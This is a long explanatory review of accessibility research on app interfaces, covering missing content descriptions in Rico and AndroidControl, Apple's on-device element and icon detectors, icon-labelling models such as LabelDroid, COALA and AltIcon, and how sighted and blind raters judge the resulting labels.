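The gap between the collections doesn't depend much on the details of the rule. Rico's records include more information about each element's type than AndroidControl's, but using it raised Rico's coverage only to 19.36%. Treating placeholder descriptions as missing slightly widened the gap, because they made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. The researchers counted a description as a placeholder if it named only the kind of element, such as "image", repeated the element's internal identifier, or was a single character or a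 number.

Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, had the lowest coverage in both collections, at 2.20% in Rico and 27.21% in AndroidControl. People use these controls to enter addresses and card numbers, so low coverage matters, but a text field without a content description is not always faulty. Ross and colleagues classed a content description on an editable text field as a fault, because TalkBack may read it out instead of what the user has typed. Developers are supposed to write a hint instead, but the 2026 rule would still count the description as missing.

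Rico doesn't record hints, so its 2.20% figure can't show how many text fields had no name. AndroidControl does record them, but counting them raised its coverage of inputs only to 30.99%. *Unblind Text Inputs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found no hints on about 76% of the text inputs in a separate collection of 4,501 Android apps. Some controls counted as nameless may still have names, because a switch can take its name from nearby text that the developer has linked to it, and the audit did not count such links. Input controls probably do lack names often, but less often than the headline figures suggest.

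Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their coverage figures lower bounds, because decorative images and names from other fields both make the gap look larger than it is. That is fair for the share of elements that have some name or don't need one, but the share with a *usable* name could be lower than the figures, because a fluent but wrong description also counts as present. In Pratt Institute's *Wikipedia Android App* (2026), a case study of one app, TalkBack read the button that shows the number of open tabs as "back". If that word came from the app's own content description, the audit would have counted the button as described, as would any other count of missing names. Users who hear "back" have no reason to doubt it, whereas they would know a name was missing if they heard "unlabeled".

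The difference of almost 40 points between Rico and AndroidControl does not measure progress between 2017 and 2024. AndroidControl covers 833 apps that its makers chose for recording tasks, while Rico came from a broad crawl of more than 9,000. They also used different capture methods and different versions of Android. AndroidControl counts an element again at each step of a recording in which it stays on screen, which gives extra weight to whatever people spend time on. To measure progress, researchers need to follow the same apps over time. Fok and colleagues did this and found no overall improvement, but their study ended in March 2021, so it can't rule out improvement since then.

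### The icons people tapped

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used AndroidControl to compare the elements that people tapped with those they didn't. The recordings store each tap as a pair of coordinates, so the researchers looked up the innermost element at that point and, if it wasn't clickable, moved outwards to the nearest clickable one. This gave them 26,205 tapped elements to compare with about 3.6 million others on the same screens.

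Among tappable graphics, 70% of those that people tapped had a description, compared with 61% of the rest, a difference of 9.0 points. About 5.5 points arose because people did more of their tapping on screens where a larger share of icons had descriptions. The other 3.5 points came from which icons they chose within a screen. To separate the two effects, the researchers randomly reassigned the taps on each screen among its icons 10,000 times, keeping the number of taps per screen the same. Any difference that remained after the shuffling had to come from the screens themselves.

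When the comparison included every element that needs a description, the result reversed, and tapped elements had slightly lower coverage than the others (54.1% against 56.9%). But most of the others were images that nobody could tap, so this comparison is weak evidence of how people choose between controls. Among clickable elements alone, tapped ones again had higher coverage, by 3.3 percentage points.

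The people in the recordings presumably worked by sight and so couldn't tell which icons had descriptions. A more likely explanation is that developers take more care with the controls people use most. In the grocery app, the basket icon might have a description because every order depends on it, while the truck icon has none.

This could inflate agents' scores, because a benchmark built from such recordings tests agents on the elements that people tapped. An agent that relies on the accessibility tree will find the basket more easily than the truck, so it will score higher than it would on a fairer mix of icons. The audit doesn't show that this happens, because AndroidControl contains recordings of people and the researchers ran no agents. An agent that also looks at the screenshot may recognize the truck without a description. And if customers mostly ask agents to use the controls that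 people tapped in the recordings, the score is about right.

The effect on an overall score would probably be small. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of icons with descriptions and 70% of icons without. It would score 84% on the tapped icons, of which 70% have descriptions, and about 82% on the others, of which 61% do. Neither score would show the 20-point drop on icons without descriptions, which is a more serious problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting success separately for the two groups, which would show the drop whether or not the test favours well-described icons.

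They also checked whether people needed more steps when a smaller share of elements had descriptions. Recordings with below-median coverage were slightly longer, at 5.71 steps against 5.39 for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of elements on all the screens a person visited, full coverage appeared to go with about 18% fewer steps than no coverage. But that adjustment is unsound, because a longer task passes through more screens and so counts more elements.

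The researchers then measured coverage on only the first screen inside the app, which is the same however long the task turns out to be. The association disappeared. Tasks at full coverage took 0.986 times as many steps as tasks at no coverage (95% confidence interval 0.895 to 1.086). This is expected for sighted users, because a missing description doesn't slow down someone who can see the icon. A TalkBack user could need many more steps, but AndroidControl has no recordings that would show this.

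## Tests of detection and icon models on unseen screens

A model that compensates for missing names and elements has to work mainly from the image of the screen. Researchers test such models on apps left out of training, and the headline scores are often high. But the scores depend on what researchers count as correct and how much weight they give to rare elements.

### How to score a detector

As well as a type, a detector gives each box it draws a confidence between 0 and 1. During training it makes guesses about screens that annotators have already marked, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to bring its boxes and types closer to theirs. Researchers then run it on new screens. To decide whether one of its boxes is close enough to an annotator's, they usually compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover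 together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose the truck icon is 40 pixels square and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues at Apple accepted anything above 0.5, a common threshold, so this box would count as correct. A box 15 pixels off would have an IoU of 0.45 and count as wrong, although its centre would still be on the icon and a double tap would still press the icon. The team therefore also scored their detector on whether the centre of each box fell inside the right element.

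Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real elements that it finds. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Average precision combines the two across all thresholds. Suppose the test screens contain four toggles and the model draws five boxes that it calls toggles:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
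|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | No | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | No | 3/5 | 3/4 |

One common version of average precision adds up the precision at each correct box and divides by the number of real elements. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 69%. The toggle the model missed adds nothing to the sum. The model finds 75% of the toggles in this example and also marks some things that aren't toggles, so average precision is not the percentage of toggles found.

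Someone has to choose the threshold a screen reader uses. With a threshold of 0.85, users of this model would hear two of the four toggles and no false ones. At 0.5, they would hear three real toggles and one false one. Apple picked a separate threshold for each type of element.

The test screens also have to be new to the model. Screens from one app share colours, fonts and icons, so if researchers shuffle all their screens and hold some back, they test the model on near copies of its training data, a problem known as leakage. Apple avoided this by putting all of an app's screens in the same set, with 72,635 screens for training and 5,002 for testing. The team tried several random splits until both sets had a similar mix of app categories, element types and screens per app. The test measures how well the detector works on new apps of the kinds it was trained on. It doesn't cover games or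 bank accounts, because Apple's workers didn't collect screens from either.

### What Apple built around the detector

Zhang and colleagues started with Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors on public tests, but it needed more than a second per screen and over 120 MB of memory, too much for a phone. They then chose a lighter design that predicts all its boxes in one pass, using a compact network called MobileNet. Buttons and icons are small compared with the cars and people that detectors are usually trained to find, so the researchers added a component that examines the image at several scales.

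The annotators had marked 741,285 pieces of text but only 1,808 sliders, and a model trained on such data can score well overall even if it misses nearly all sliders. To improve detection of rare types, the team added altered copies of them to the training data and gave errors on them more weight.

They also changed the list of types to suit the model. They split checkboxes and toggles into selected and unselected types because the two states look different. The split also meant the phone didn't have to run another model to work out the state. An early version of the detector labelled most things at the bottom of the screen as tabs, even in apps that had none, so the team dropped the tab bar item type and wrote rules that assemble tabs from the icons and text found there.

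Other rules correct the detector's mistakes. Text recognition adds words that the detector missed. A segmented control is a row of joined buttons, one of which is selected. The detector sometimes finds only some of the segments, so a rule turns any other text in the same row into segments too. The software identifies the selected tab or segment mainly by its different colour. It chose correctly on 90.5% of the 936 test screens where it found tabs, but on only 73.6% of the 337 where it found segmented controls. When it chooses wrongly, a grocery customer might hear that "Delivery" is selected when the order is set to "Collection".

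Grouping cut the average number of stops on a screen from 21.8 to 12.1 in a random sample of 300 screens. Two of the researchers checked the 1,568 groups and found 88 that joined unrelated elements, and 99 places where the rules missed a group. Grouping can also make a button unreachable if the software wrongly classifies the button inside a group as not clickable. Screen reader users told Apple that faster navigation was worth losing some elements, which is reasonable on a news page but less so at a checkout.

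To put the boxes in reading order, the software cuts the screen wherever a horizontal line can cross it without touching anything. It then cuts each band vertically in the same way, and repeats the process until no more cuts are possible. It reads whatever is left from top to bottom and left to right. Ten accessibility experts at Apple wrote down the correct order for 380 screens, and the software matched it exactly on 280 (73.7%). On 345, it made fewer than one error per ten elements. The researchers judged that 12 of the other 35 had more than one sensible order. Better grouping would have improved 19, so grouping mistakes often cause reading-order mistakes.

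### Scores by type of element

Apple's scores vary widely between types:

| Type | Average precision, IoU above 0.5 | Average precision, centre of box | Number in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle, unselected | 91.7% | 91.7% | 247 |
| Toggle, selected | 90.5% | 92.0% | 131 |
| Text | 87.5% | 91.7% | 47,045 |
| Container | 82.1% | 83.0% | 11,528 |
| Icon | 79.7% | 88.0% | 21,875 |
| Text field | 79.2% | 79.5% | 1,379 |
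| Checkbox, unselected | 77.5% | 79.1% | 471 |
| Picture | 72.0% | 76.9% | 9,211 |
| Page control | 65.4% | 87.3% | 454 |
| Dialog | 62.9% | 63.3% | 264 |
| Slider | 55.6% | 63.0% | 110 |
| Segmented control | 55.1% | 57.6% | 1,036 |
| Checkbox, selected | 27.4% | 27.4% | 119 |

The plain mean of the thirteen IoU scores is 71.3%. Zhang and colleagues also report a mean weighted by how often each type occurs. If type $i$ has $n_i$ elements in the test and an average precision of $AP_i$, the weighted mean is:

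$$\frac{\sum_i n_i \, AP_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{77{,}625}{93{,}870} \approx 82.7\%$$

The paper's text gives 82.7%, but its table misprints this as 87.5%. The counts give 82.7% for the IoU scores and 87.5% for the centre-of-box scores.

Selected checkboxes hardly affect the weighted mean of 82.7%, because they are only 119 of the 93,870 elements. If the detector had found all of them perfectly, the weighted mean would have risen by 119 × (1 − 0.274)/93,870, or 0.09 percentage points. If it had found none, the weighted mean would still have rounded to 82.7%. Perfect detection of selected checkboxes would have raised the plain mean much more, from 71.3% to 76.9%. Text makes up half the test, so the weighted mean mostly reflects how well the detector finds text, which separate text recognition handles better.

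The detector often mistook selected checkboxes for icons, and sometimes for pictures. A tick in a small square looks a lot like an icon. Rarity may contribute, but it can't fully explain the errors, because selected toggles and sliders are about as rare and score much higher. Using the centre of the bounding box doesn't improve the checkbox score at all, which is consistent with the model finding the checkbox but giving it the wrong type. Zhang and colleagues thought that a second model, trained to tell ticked boxes from icons, could double the recall. The 27.4% score is a rough estimate because it is based on only 119 examples, which may come from a small number of apps, but the next-lowest score is twice as high.

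Suppose a pharmacy's app gives VoiceOver no accessibility information, and its consent form has an already ticked box beside "Share my prescription history with research partners". If the detector mistakes the box for an icon, the user may hear "checkmark", or nothing helpful, instead of hearing that it is a selected checkbox. The user might then leave the box ticked when they want to refuse, or double-tap and untick it when they want to agree. VoiceOver will probably read the sentence beside the box correctly, so the user has little reason to suspect an error.

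### LabelDroid and developers' own names

A detector can find an icon but not identify what it does. Naming icons requires different training data, which some developers have already written in the form of content descriptions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unblind Your Apps*, used these descriptions as ground truth for LabelDroid, a model that writes labels for image buttons. They crawled 15,087 Android apps, removed useless descriptions, and machine-translated those in other languages into English. The useless descriptions included "image button", "untitled", and the name of the app, which was the description of every button in Ringtone Maker. This left 19,233 buttons with descriptions, from 7,594 apps. They held out a tenth of the apps for testing.

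LabelDroid labels a button using only its pixels. One network turns the image into a set of features, and another generates the label one word at a time from those features and the preceding words. The label exactly matched the developer's for 60.7% of the test buttons.

Exact matching can be too strict. The team looked at 98 mismatches and judged that 41 of LabelDroid's labels were acceptable alternatives, such as "open navigation drawer" where the developer had written "menu". In three more, the developer's label was wrong, including one that described a download button as "story content image".

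To compare LabelDroid with people, the team had three people, all students or research staff with Android development experience, write labels for 156 unnamed buttons in 12 popular apps. A professional developer, who didn't know which labels came from the model, rated LabelDroid's at 3.97 out of 5 on average and the three people's at between 3.06 and 3.62. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single rater.

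### Why the icon's image isn't enough

Exact matching can also overstate a model's usefulness. Mehralian, Salehnamadi and Malek (2021), in *Data-Driven Accessibility Repair Revisited*, examined 21,864 icons from the apps that LabelDroid's makers had crawled and found 3,061 different labels. Three labels accounted for 51.6% of the icons, while 2,484 appeared only once. Several of the most frequent labels, such as "Navigate up" and "More options", come with the standard components in Android Studio. These icons rarely lack a name, so a model that can name them is of little use.

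The three researchers retrained LabelDroid on its original data and scored the ready-made labels separately. The model matched the labels of 90% of the 866 test icons that had ready-made labels and 17% of the other 1,010. Its overall rate of 51% is far from its rate on either group. Training it on a more balanced set of labels made it worse.

Part of the trouble is that one picture can need many names. Among 178 plus icons, Mehralian and colleagues found 61 different labels. In a messaging app a plus might mean "create new contact", and in a music app "add a playlist". They therefore measured how much various clues reveal about the words in a label, using mutual information:

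$$MI(T,C)=H(T)-H(T\mid C)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the words $T$, and $H(T\mid C)$ is the uncertainty left once the clue $C$ is known. A clue that gives no information about the words scores 0. The icon's identifier in the app's code was the best clue, scoring 0.73. The identifiers of its container and of the elements beside it each scored about 0.57. The app's category scored only 0.09, perhaps because a music app, for example, has plus buttons for several purposes.

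The team's own model, COALA, uses these clues and the icon's image. On icons without ready-made labels, it matched 38% of the developers' labels exactly, compared with 14% for LabelDroid. In a painting app, for example, LabelDroid labelled a marker pen "edit", while COALA labelled it "marker", probably helped by the other painting tools beside it.

The strongest clue is still text that a developer typed. An icon named "create_playlist" in the code nearly has its label already, while the name "myButton" gives COALA no useful information. If developers who skip content descriptions also tend to choose vague identifiers, COALA will do worst on the apps that need it most. That is a guess, and these tests could not have detected the problem because every icon in them already had a description.

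COALA also did modestly better than LabelDroid in a user study. Volunteers recruited through social media looked at icons highlighted on screenshots and rated four labels for each icon from 1 to 5. Mehralian and colleagues discarded the scores of people who had rated identical labels differently, and removed icons that people couldn't make out. This left 514 responses on 156 icons. Developers' labels averaged 3.91, COALA's 3.15, LabelDroid's 2.83 and random labels 1.13.

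This result can be reconciled with the earlier one, in which LabelDroid beat people, because the two studies compared it with different groups. The people in the earlier study were working out the purpose of buttons in somebody else's app, whereas the developers in the COALA study had built the buttons and had taken the trouble to describe them. Together, the results suggest that LabelDroid could match an outsider's guess but not the label of a developer who makes the effort.

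Mehralian and colleagues advise more caution with labels extracted automatically from apps. For one icon in their test, both models wrote "Pause" and scored lower because the developer's description was "Congratulations". An error like this makes a good model look slightly worse if it is in a test set, but it can do more harm in a training set because the model may learn to repeat it.

### Separate models for common and rare icons

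Jieshan Chen, who led the work on LabelDroid, also led the Apple project that sorted iPhone icons into 98 common types and 331 long-tail types. Chen and colleagues trained two models on those icons because a method that works with thousands of examples tends to fail with a few dozen.

The model for common icons chooses between the 98 types and a further option, "long-tail". The most frequent type has about 36,000 examples and the rarest a few hundred, so the team trained it with focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already finds easy:

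$$L=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct type, and $\gamma$ controls how heavily easy examples are discounted. With $\gamma = 2$, a common setting, an icon keeps 1% of its usual weight when $p = 0.9$ and 81% when $p = 0.1$. After the first thousand back arrows, further ones have little effect, and training concentrates on icons the model still gets wrong.

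Icons that come out as "long-tail" go to a second model, which compares them with prototypes. A network $f$ turns each icon into a list of numbers, so that similar icons get similar lists. The prototype $c_k$ of a type is the average over its known examples $S_k$, and a new icon $q$ gets the type with the nearest prototype:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}f(x), \qquad \text{type}(q)=\arg\min_k \lVert f(q)-c_k\rVert$$

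In each round of training, the team drew 50 icon types at random, built a prototype of each from two examples, and had the model sort 20 other icons of each type. This teaches the model to compare icons rather than memorise a fixed list, so developers can add a new type by supplying a few examples.

On icons from unseen apps, the common-icon model was right 96.3% of the time and the prototype model 78.6%. The simplest alternative for rare icons, which compared them without further training, was right 68.5% of the time. Many of the remaining errors involved icons that depict the same thing differently, such as two kinds of ruler. The team left out 47 long-tail types that appeared in only one app, because their training and test examples would have been almost identical. The 78.6% figure therefore excludes many of the rarest icons, on which the model would presumably do worse.

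Frequent icons also raised the 96.3% figure. When the team calculated recall for each icon type separately and averaged the results, they got 89.5%.

### Five icons in a row

These figures assume that someone has already cut the icon neatly out of the screenshot. In practice a detector has to find it first. Chen and colleagues ran the whole system on test screens and found that the detector recognized 93.8% of the icons as icons. It took another 1.9% for pictures and missed the remaining 4.3%, though some of those were icons in the background that it was right to ignore. Of the icons it found, the system named 90.7% correctly. The chance that an icon gets through both steps is therefore:

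$$0.938 \times 0.907 \approx 0.85$$

Suppose a customer has to use five unnamed icons to order groceries. If each icon has an 85% chance of getting a correct name and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are correct is $0.85^5$, or about 44%, so more than half of such customers would encounter at least one missing or wrong name.

Errors are probably not independent, because icons in the same app tend to share a style. If errors cluster in certain apps, more customers will get all five correct names, up to 85%. But the others will meet several wrong names in the same app and may have to give up. One wrong name does not always stop a customer, who can often try the button and go back.

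The full system was less accurate on rare icons. It correctly named 79.5% of the rare icons it found, but when it announced a rare type, it was right only 60% of the time, because it sent common icons to the prototype model whenever it wasn't confident about them. Users therefore have more reason to doubt a rare label such as "truck" than a common one such as "back".

The system also looks for small symbols that change an icon's meaning, such as a plus on a folder or a line through a camera. Only 2.6% of the icons in a sample had one, so the team pasted symbols onto ordinary icons to make 35,389 artificial training examples for each kind of symbol. The model was 95.2% accurate on artificial icons and 87.4% on 463 real ones, half of which contained a symbol.

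The model did much worse on a more natural mix of icons. Among 2,064 test icons, it detected 15 crossed-out marks, meaning "disabled", and 14 of them were wrong. A user could hear "camera, disabled" while the camera is on, which is worse than hearing only "camera". The 14 false marks are an error rate of less than 1% across all the icons. When a symbol is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even at a low error rate, and a test in which half the icons contain a symbol won't reveal the problem.

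### Multimodal models that label icons

Recent research on labelling icons with multimodal models has focused on what information to give the models. Haque built AltIcon, a tool that labels icons while a developer is still writing the app. When the developer adds an icon, AltIcon collects its identifier, any text inside the image, and the names of its container and neighbours. It sends these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which returns a label of two to seven words that AltIcon adds to the code. In a survey of 52 developers, most of them beginners, 44% wanted such a tool to act as soon as they added an element.

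Haque fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,425 icons from Rico with human captions and tested it on 1,635 others. The fine-tuning cost about 37 dollars. The main measure was CIDEr, which compares a label with several human captions and gives more credit for distinctive words than for common ones. Scores can exceed 100.

| Model | What it received | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| LabelDroid | Icon | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o without further training | Icon and nearby names | 61.6 |
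| COALA | Icon and nearby names | 66.3 |
| PaliGemma, a smaller Google model | Icon | 101.3 |
| PaliGemma | Whole screen | 127.1 |
| AltIcon | Icon and nearby names | 138.3 |

Surprisingly, plain GPT-4o scored below COALA, a far smaller model from 2021. This is probably partly because COALA had trained on captions from the same collection and picked up their style of wording. On METEOR, a measure that accepts synonyms, GPT-4o beat COALA by 18.7 to 14.2. The gap between GPT-4o and AltIcon therefore likely reflects some improvement in phrasing as well as in understanding.

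Context mattered here too, as removing the names of the icon's container and neighbours lowered AltIcon's score more than removing any other clue. But Haque reviewed 50 of the labels with the lowest scores and attributed 16 to misleading names around the icon and 11 to the icon's appearance. In one of those 11, AltIcon labelled part of an advertisement "play button" because it looked like one. Ten of the 50 labels were valid but worded differently from the captions, and in seven cases the human annotators had disagreed about what the icon meant.

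AltIcon has information that a screen reader may never get, and the developer can correct its mistakes before anyone hears them. It can't help with apps that nobody maintains, and those apps were one of Apple's reasons for working from pixels.

A tool that runs on the finished app can check what a button does. In *Caption*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025) describe software that presses a button, captures the next screen, and gives both screens to Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate a label. They tested it on image buttons from three collections of Android screens, including Rico, and had seven people compare its labels with human annotations. The raters preferred Caption's labels 52.2% of the time and the human annotations 25.7%.

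The raters preferred Caption 39.5% of the time and a model that had seen only the first screen 34.3% of the time. Seeing the next screen therefore helps only a little on average, and most of the advantage over human annotators probably comes from the model itself. The average may understate the next screen's value for ambiguous icons, since it adds little for clear ones such as a magnifying glass. Zhong and colleagues leave testing with regular screen reader users to future work.

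GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably produce better labels. An icon whose purpose isn't visible on the screen will still be difficult to label.

### Rebuilding a whole tree on the Mac

Desktop programs have larger windows than phone apps, with nested toolbars, sidebars and panels. Screen reader users need to know how the elements are grouped, because a flat list of buttons would take a long time to get through even if each were correctly named. Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Screen2AX* that only 33% of the macOS apps they investigated had complete accessibility support. Their system builds the whole accessibility tree from a screenshot, using detection models to find the elements and multimodal models to describe and organise them. They also released three datasets covering 302 apps.

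Screen2AX rebuilt the trees with an F1 score of 79%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the system's precision and recall were equal, about one in five of the items it produced would be wrong, and it would miss about one in five of the real ones. In a tree, an error near the top can matter more than one near the bottom. If the system puts a toolbar inside the wrong panel, every button on the toolbar becomes harder to find, even if all the buttons are named correctly.

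Muryn and colleagues also tested how well software agents could act on instructions using these trees. Agents did 2.2 times as well with Screen2AX as with the accessibility information that the apps supplied. Screen2AX also beat OmniParser V2, a Microsoft tool that finds elements in screenshots, on ScreenSpot, a test of locating the element that an instruction refers to. The ratio of 2.2 doesn't show how often agents succeeded, since their success rate could have risen from 10% to 22% or from 40% to 88%. The result also covers only agents, which can process a cluttered tree much faster than a screen reader user can listen to it.

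Agent developers increasingly combine accessibility trees with screenshots. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which describes a large collection of training data for computer-use agents, reports that macOS's System Settings draws some controls that have no matching entry in the accessibility tree. The project used OmniParser to find them in the screenshot. Elsewhere on the Mac, its software discards any element whose text, description and value are all empty. This removes clutter, but it would also remove an unnamed truck icon, so an agent trained on the filtered data would get less practice with the controls that most need a model's help.

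Other agents skip the tree and work from pixels alone. According to *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026), they do this partly because reading the tree is often slow and works differently on each platform, but they lose precision about what the elements are. Apple's checkbox scores are an example of this loss. A properly built tree records whether a box is ticked, whereas a model working from pixels has to infer it.

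General models have also made leakage a problem again. Apple could keep its test apps separate because it controlled all the interface data used to train its detector. Rico has been public since 2017, and companies train multimodal models on much of the web, so GPT-4o may have been trained on Rico's screens, and even the captions, before Haque tested it. Splitting the icons by app can't prevent this. Researchers could test on apps released after a model's training data ends, which would also replace 2017 designs with current ones.

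## Who judges whether a label is right

Most of the tests so far counted a label as right if it matched what an annotator or developer had written. Some researchers also ask people to rate labels, but in studies of icons these raters have mostly been sighted. Sighted raters can tell whether a label fits the icon, but they can't judge as easily whether it would be enough for someone who can't see it.

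### Twenty-three raters without disabilities

After testing the accuracy of their icon models, Chen and colleagues at Apple studied how useful the labels were. They recruited 23 workers without disabilities who had not annotated the icons. The team wanted raters who could see each icon and so check the system's accuracy directly, and left studies with blind and low-vision people to future work. Raters do need to see an icon to confirm that it shows a truck, but that is a weaker reason for choosing sighted raters here, because the workers were rating usefulness.

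The team took 2,064 icons from its test set, up to five of each type. Two workers saw each icon on its original screen and rated both the annotators' name and the model's name for it as not useful, somewhat useful or very useful.

| Ratings | Annotators' name | Model's name |
|---|---|---|
| Both workers said "very useful" | 88.2% | 72.2% |
| At least one said "very useful" | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| At least one said "not useful" | 3.4% | 19.7% |
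| Both said "not useful" | 0.7% | 13.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The paper's main result is that 80.3% of the model's names were useful, but it defines that figure in two ways. In the results section, it is the share of names that both workers found at least somewhat useful. In the introduction and closing summary, it is the share that at least one worker found useful, which would be 86.2% according to the results. The stricter definition is probably right, because it fits the other numbers. About three-quarters of the rated icons were long-tail icons, which are much rarer on an ordinary screen, so the share of useful names there would probably be higher than 80%.

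The kappa of 0.28 seems to suggest that the workers agreed less about the annotators' names than about the model's. In fact they agreed slightly more often. The average of the table's first two rows shows that workers called the annotators' names "very useful" about 93% of the time, so two workers would agree on about 86% of icons by chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

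$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1-p_e) \approx 0.86 + 0.28 \times 0.14 \approx 0.90$$

For the model's names, the same calculation gives chance agreement of about 63% and observed agreement of about 87%. Kappa is low for the annotators' names because nearly all the ratings were the same, so the raters had little room to agree beyond chance.

The low kappa still shows that workers often disagreed about the few names that either of them disliked. At least one worker called 70 of the annotators' names "not useful", but the other worker called 37 of those "very useful". The workers were much more consistent about outright errors. Both rejected 285 of the model's names, and the model had misidentified the icon in 256 of those. Sighted raters therefore seem good at catching a wrong name but less reliable at deciding whether a correct name is good enough, which is where screen reader users could add most.

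### Naming a button without pressing it

The crowdworkers who named Rico's buttons for Widget Captioning saw only a still screenshot, while Caption's model also received the next screen as input. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, seven raters aged 20 to 33 compared the two sets of labels for 134 buttons. They preferred the model's labels about twice as often as the crowdworkers' and favoured neither label in about 22% of ratings. Agreement between the raters was moderate (kappa = 0.42).

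Some buttons do something their appearance doesn't suggest, and an annotator who can't press them can't find out. A careful annotator might reasonably label the truck icon "delivery options" when it actually opens a map with the driver on it. The raters had apparently seen the next screen, since the team threw out examples that showed an implausible transition, so they were judging the crowdworkers' guesses with information the crowdworkers never had. That is a fair way to compare labels, but it doesn't show that the crowdworkers were careless. The missing screen also doesn't explain the whole gap, since a model that saw only the first screen did almost as well as Caption.

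No regular screen reader users took part, and their preferences might have been different. Research on video descriptions offers some indirect evidence. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind and low-vision people compared machine-written descriptions with those of novice human describers, without knowing which was which. They chose the machine's more than 80% of the time in every category of video. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made a harder comparison, between models' descriptions and those of professional teams that each paired a sighted writer with a blind one. People narrowly preferred the professionals' descriptions, in a study that included seven blind and low-vision participants. So blind users might well prefer Caption's labels to crowdworkers' too, but Caption has not yet been compared with a professional who can press the button and has a blind colleague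 to check the label.

### "Down arrow" or "move item down"

A sighted rater can easily confirm that an icon is a down arrow, but the label "down arrow" doesn't much help someone who hears it. On a shopping list, the arrow might move an item down, show its details or download the whole list. If it moves the item, "move item down" is a better label because the user knows what a double tap will do.

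Guidance for web developers also favours names that describe a control's function. An editor's draft from the W3C, which sets web standards, recommends the name "Close" for a "×" button that closes a dialog. Hidde's *Better accessible names* calls this "function over form". MDN's *Accessible name*, a reference page for developers, adds that names should generally be unique on a page. In a list of twelve groceries, a button named "move milk down" would therefore be better than one of twelve named "move item down".

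Apple's icon system labels icons by their appearance. Chen and colleagues give the example of a media player in which it labels one icon "Down Arrow", although in many players that arrow closes the full-screen view. They recognize the problem, noting that a video camera icon can mean "upload video" in an editing app and "start video conference" in a calling app.

Naming an icon's appearance instead of its function also has an advantage. A user who hears "down arrow" knows the function is uncertain and may proceed carefully, but one who hears "download list" has no reason to hesitate, even if the label is wrong. According to *CANVAS* (2026), MacLeod and colleagues found that blind people trusted image captions too much when the wording sounded certain. A model could reasonably name the function when nearby text or the next screen supports it, and otherwise name the shape.

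### What screen reader users ask for

*Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten screen reader users in China, eight of them blind and two with light perception. Eight participants described controls or content with missing or overly generic names. Eight also wanted to hear what something was, such as a product or a store, before its details. But seven stressed that they still needed details that affect a decision, such as price or material. One participant wanted a product's name and price read together, and another described hearing "the 19th" without knowing the month.

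A three-point rating of a single icon can't capture most of this. For example, "truck" may be a good name for the picture, but the customer wants to know which of two orders the icon belongs to.

Hu and colleagues also stepped through 50 screens from ten popular Chinese apps with TalkBack. They judged that 535 of the 1,858 stops, or 28.8%, gave the listener no meaningful information. At some of these stops, TalkBack read out nothing or a generic label such as "icon". At others, it read out a string of code such as "01CN01pv1no7qe2iL1chua".

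*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools to identify products in photos. The error they reported most often was an accurate caption that left out something critical. One respondent's tool identified a product as "beans" without saying which kind. A sighted rater who compared that caption with the photo could fairly mark it correct. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked such captions with a sighted person.

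### Photographs by blind people, answers by sighted people

In the VizWiz dataset, blind people took the photographs and sighted people wrote the answers. The dataset came from a phone app that let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from a person. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, started with 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share. They removed more than 7,000, mainly to protect privacy, and others because the recording contained no usable question. The privacy filter covered prescriptions and addressed mail, which are among the things a blind person may most need help reading.

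Ten crowdworkers then answered each of the remaining 31,173 questions. Gurari and colleagues intended the answers to represent "common sense from sighted people". For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the workers said the photo was unsuitable or didn't contain the answer.

The photographs and questions were valuable even though sighted people wrote the answers. Models trained on an ordinary question-answering dataset scored about 14% on VizWiz, but training on VizWiz itself raised this to about 47%, compared with 75% for people. These are 2018 models, far weaker than today's.

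The answers are harder to defend as ground truth. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) cites earlier findings that the workers agreed unanimously on only 9% of questions and were unsure what blind people would find useful. The 9% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because ten people seldom type exactly the same words. On 73% of the questions, more than three workers gave the same answer.

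Better instructions help only if they reflect what blind people need. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) describes instructions that told crowdworkers captioning VizWiz photos to include whatever might matter to a blind person, but not to mention problems with image quality. Of those who answered Garg and colleagues' question about the process, two-thirds said that taking a good photo was the hardest part. Several respondents wanted to know how to fix a bad photo, which captions can't help with if they leave out problems such as blur.

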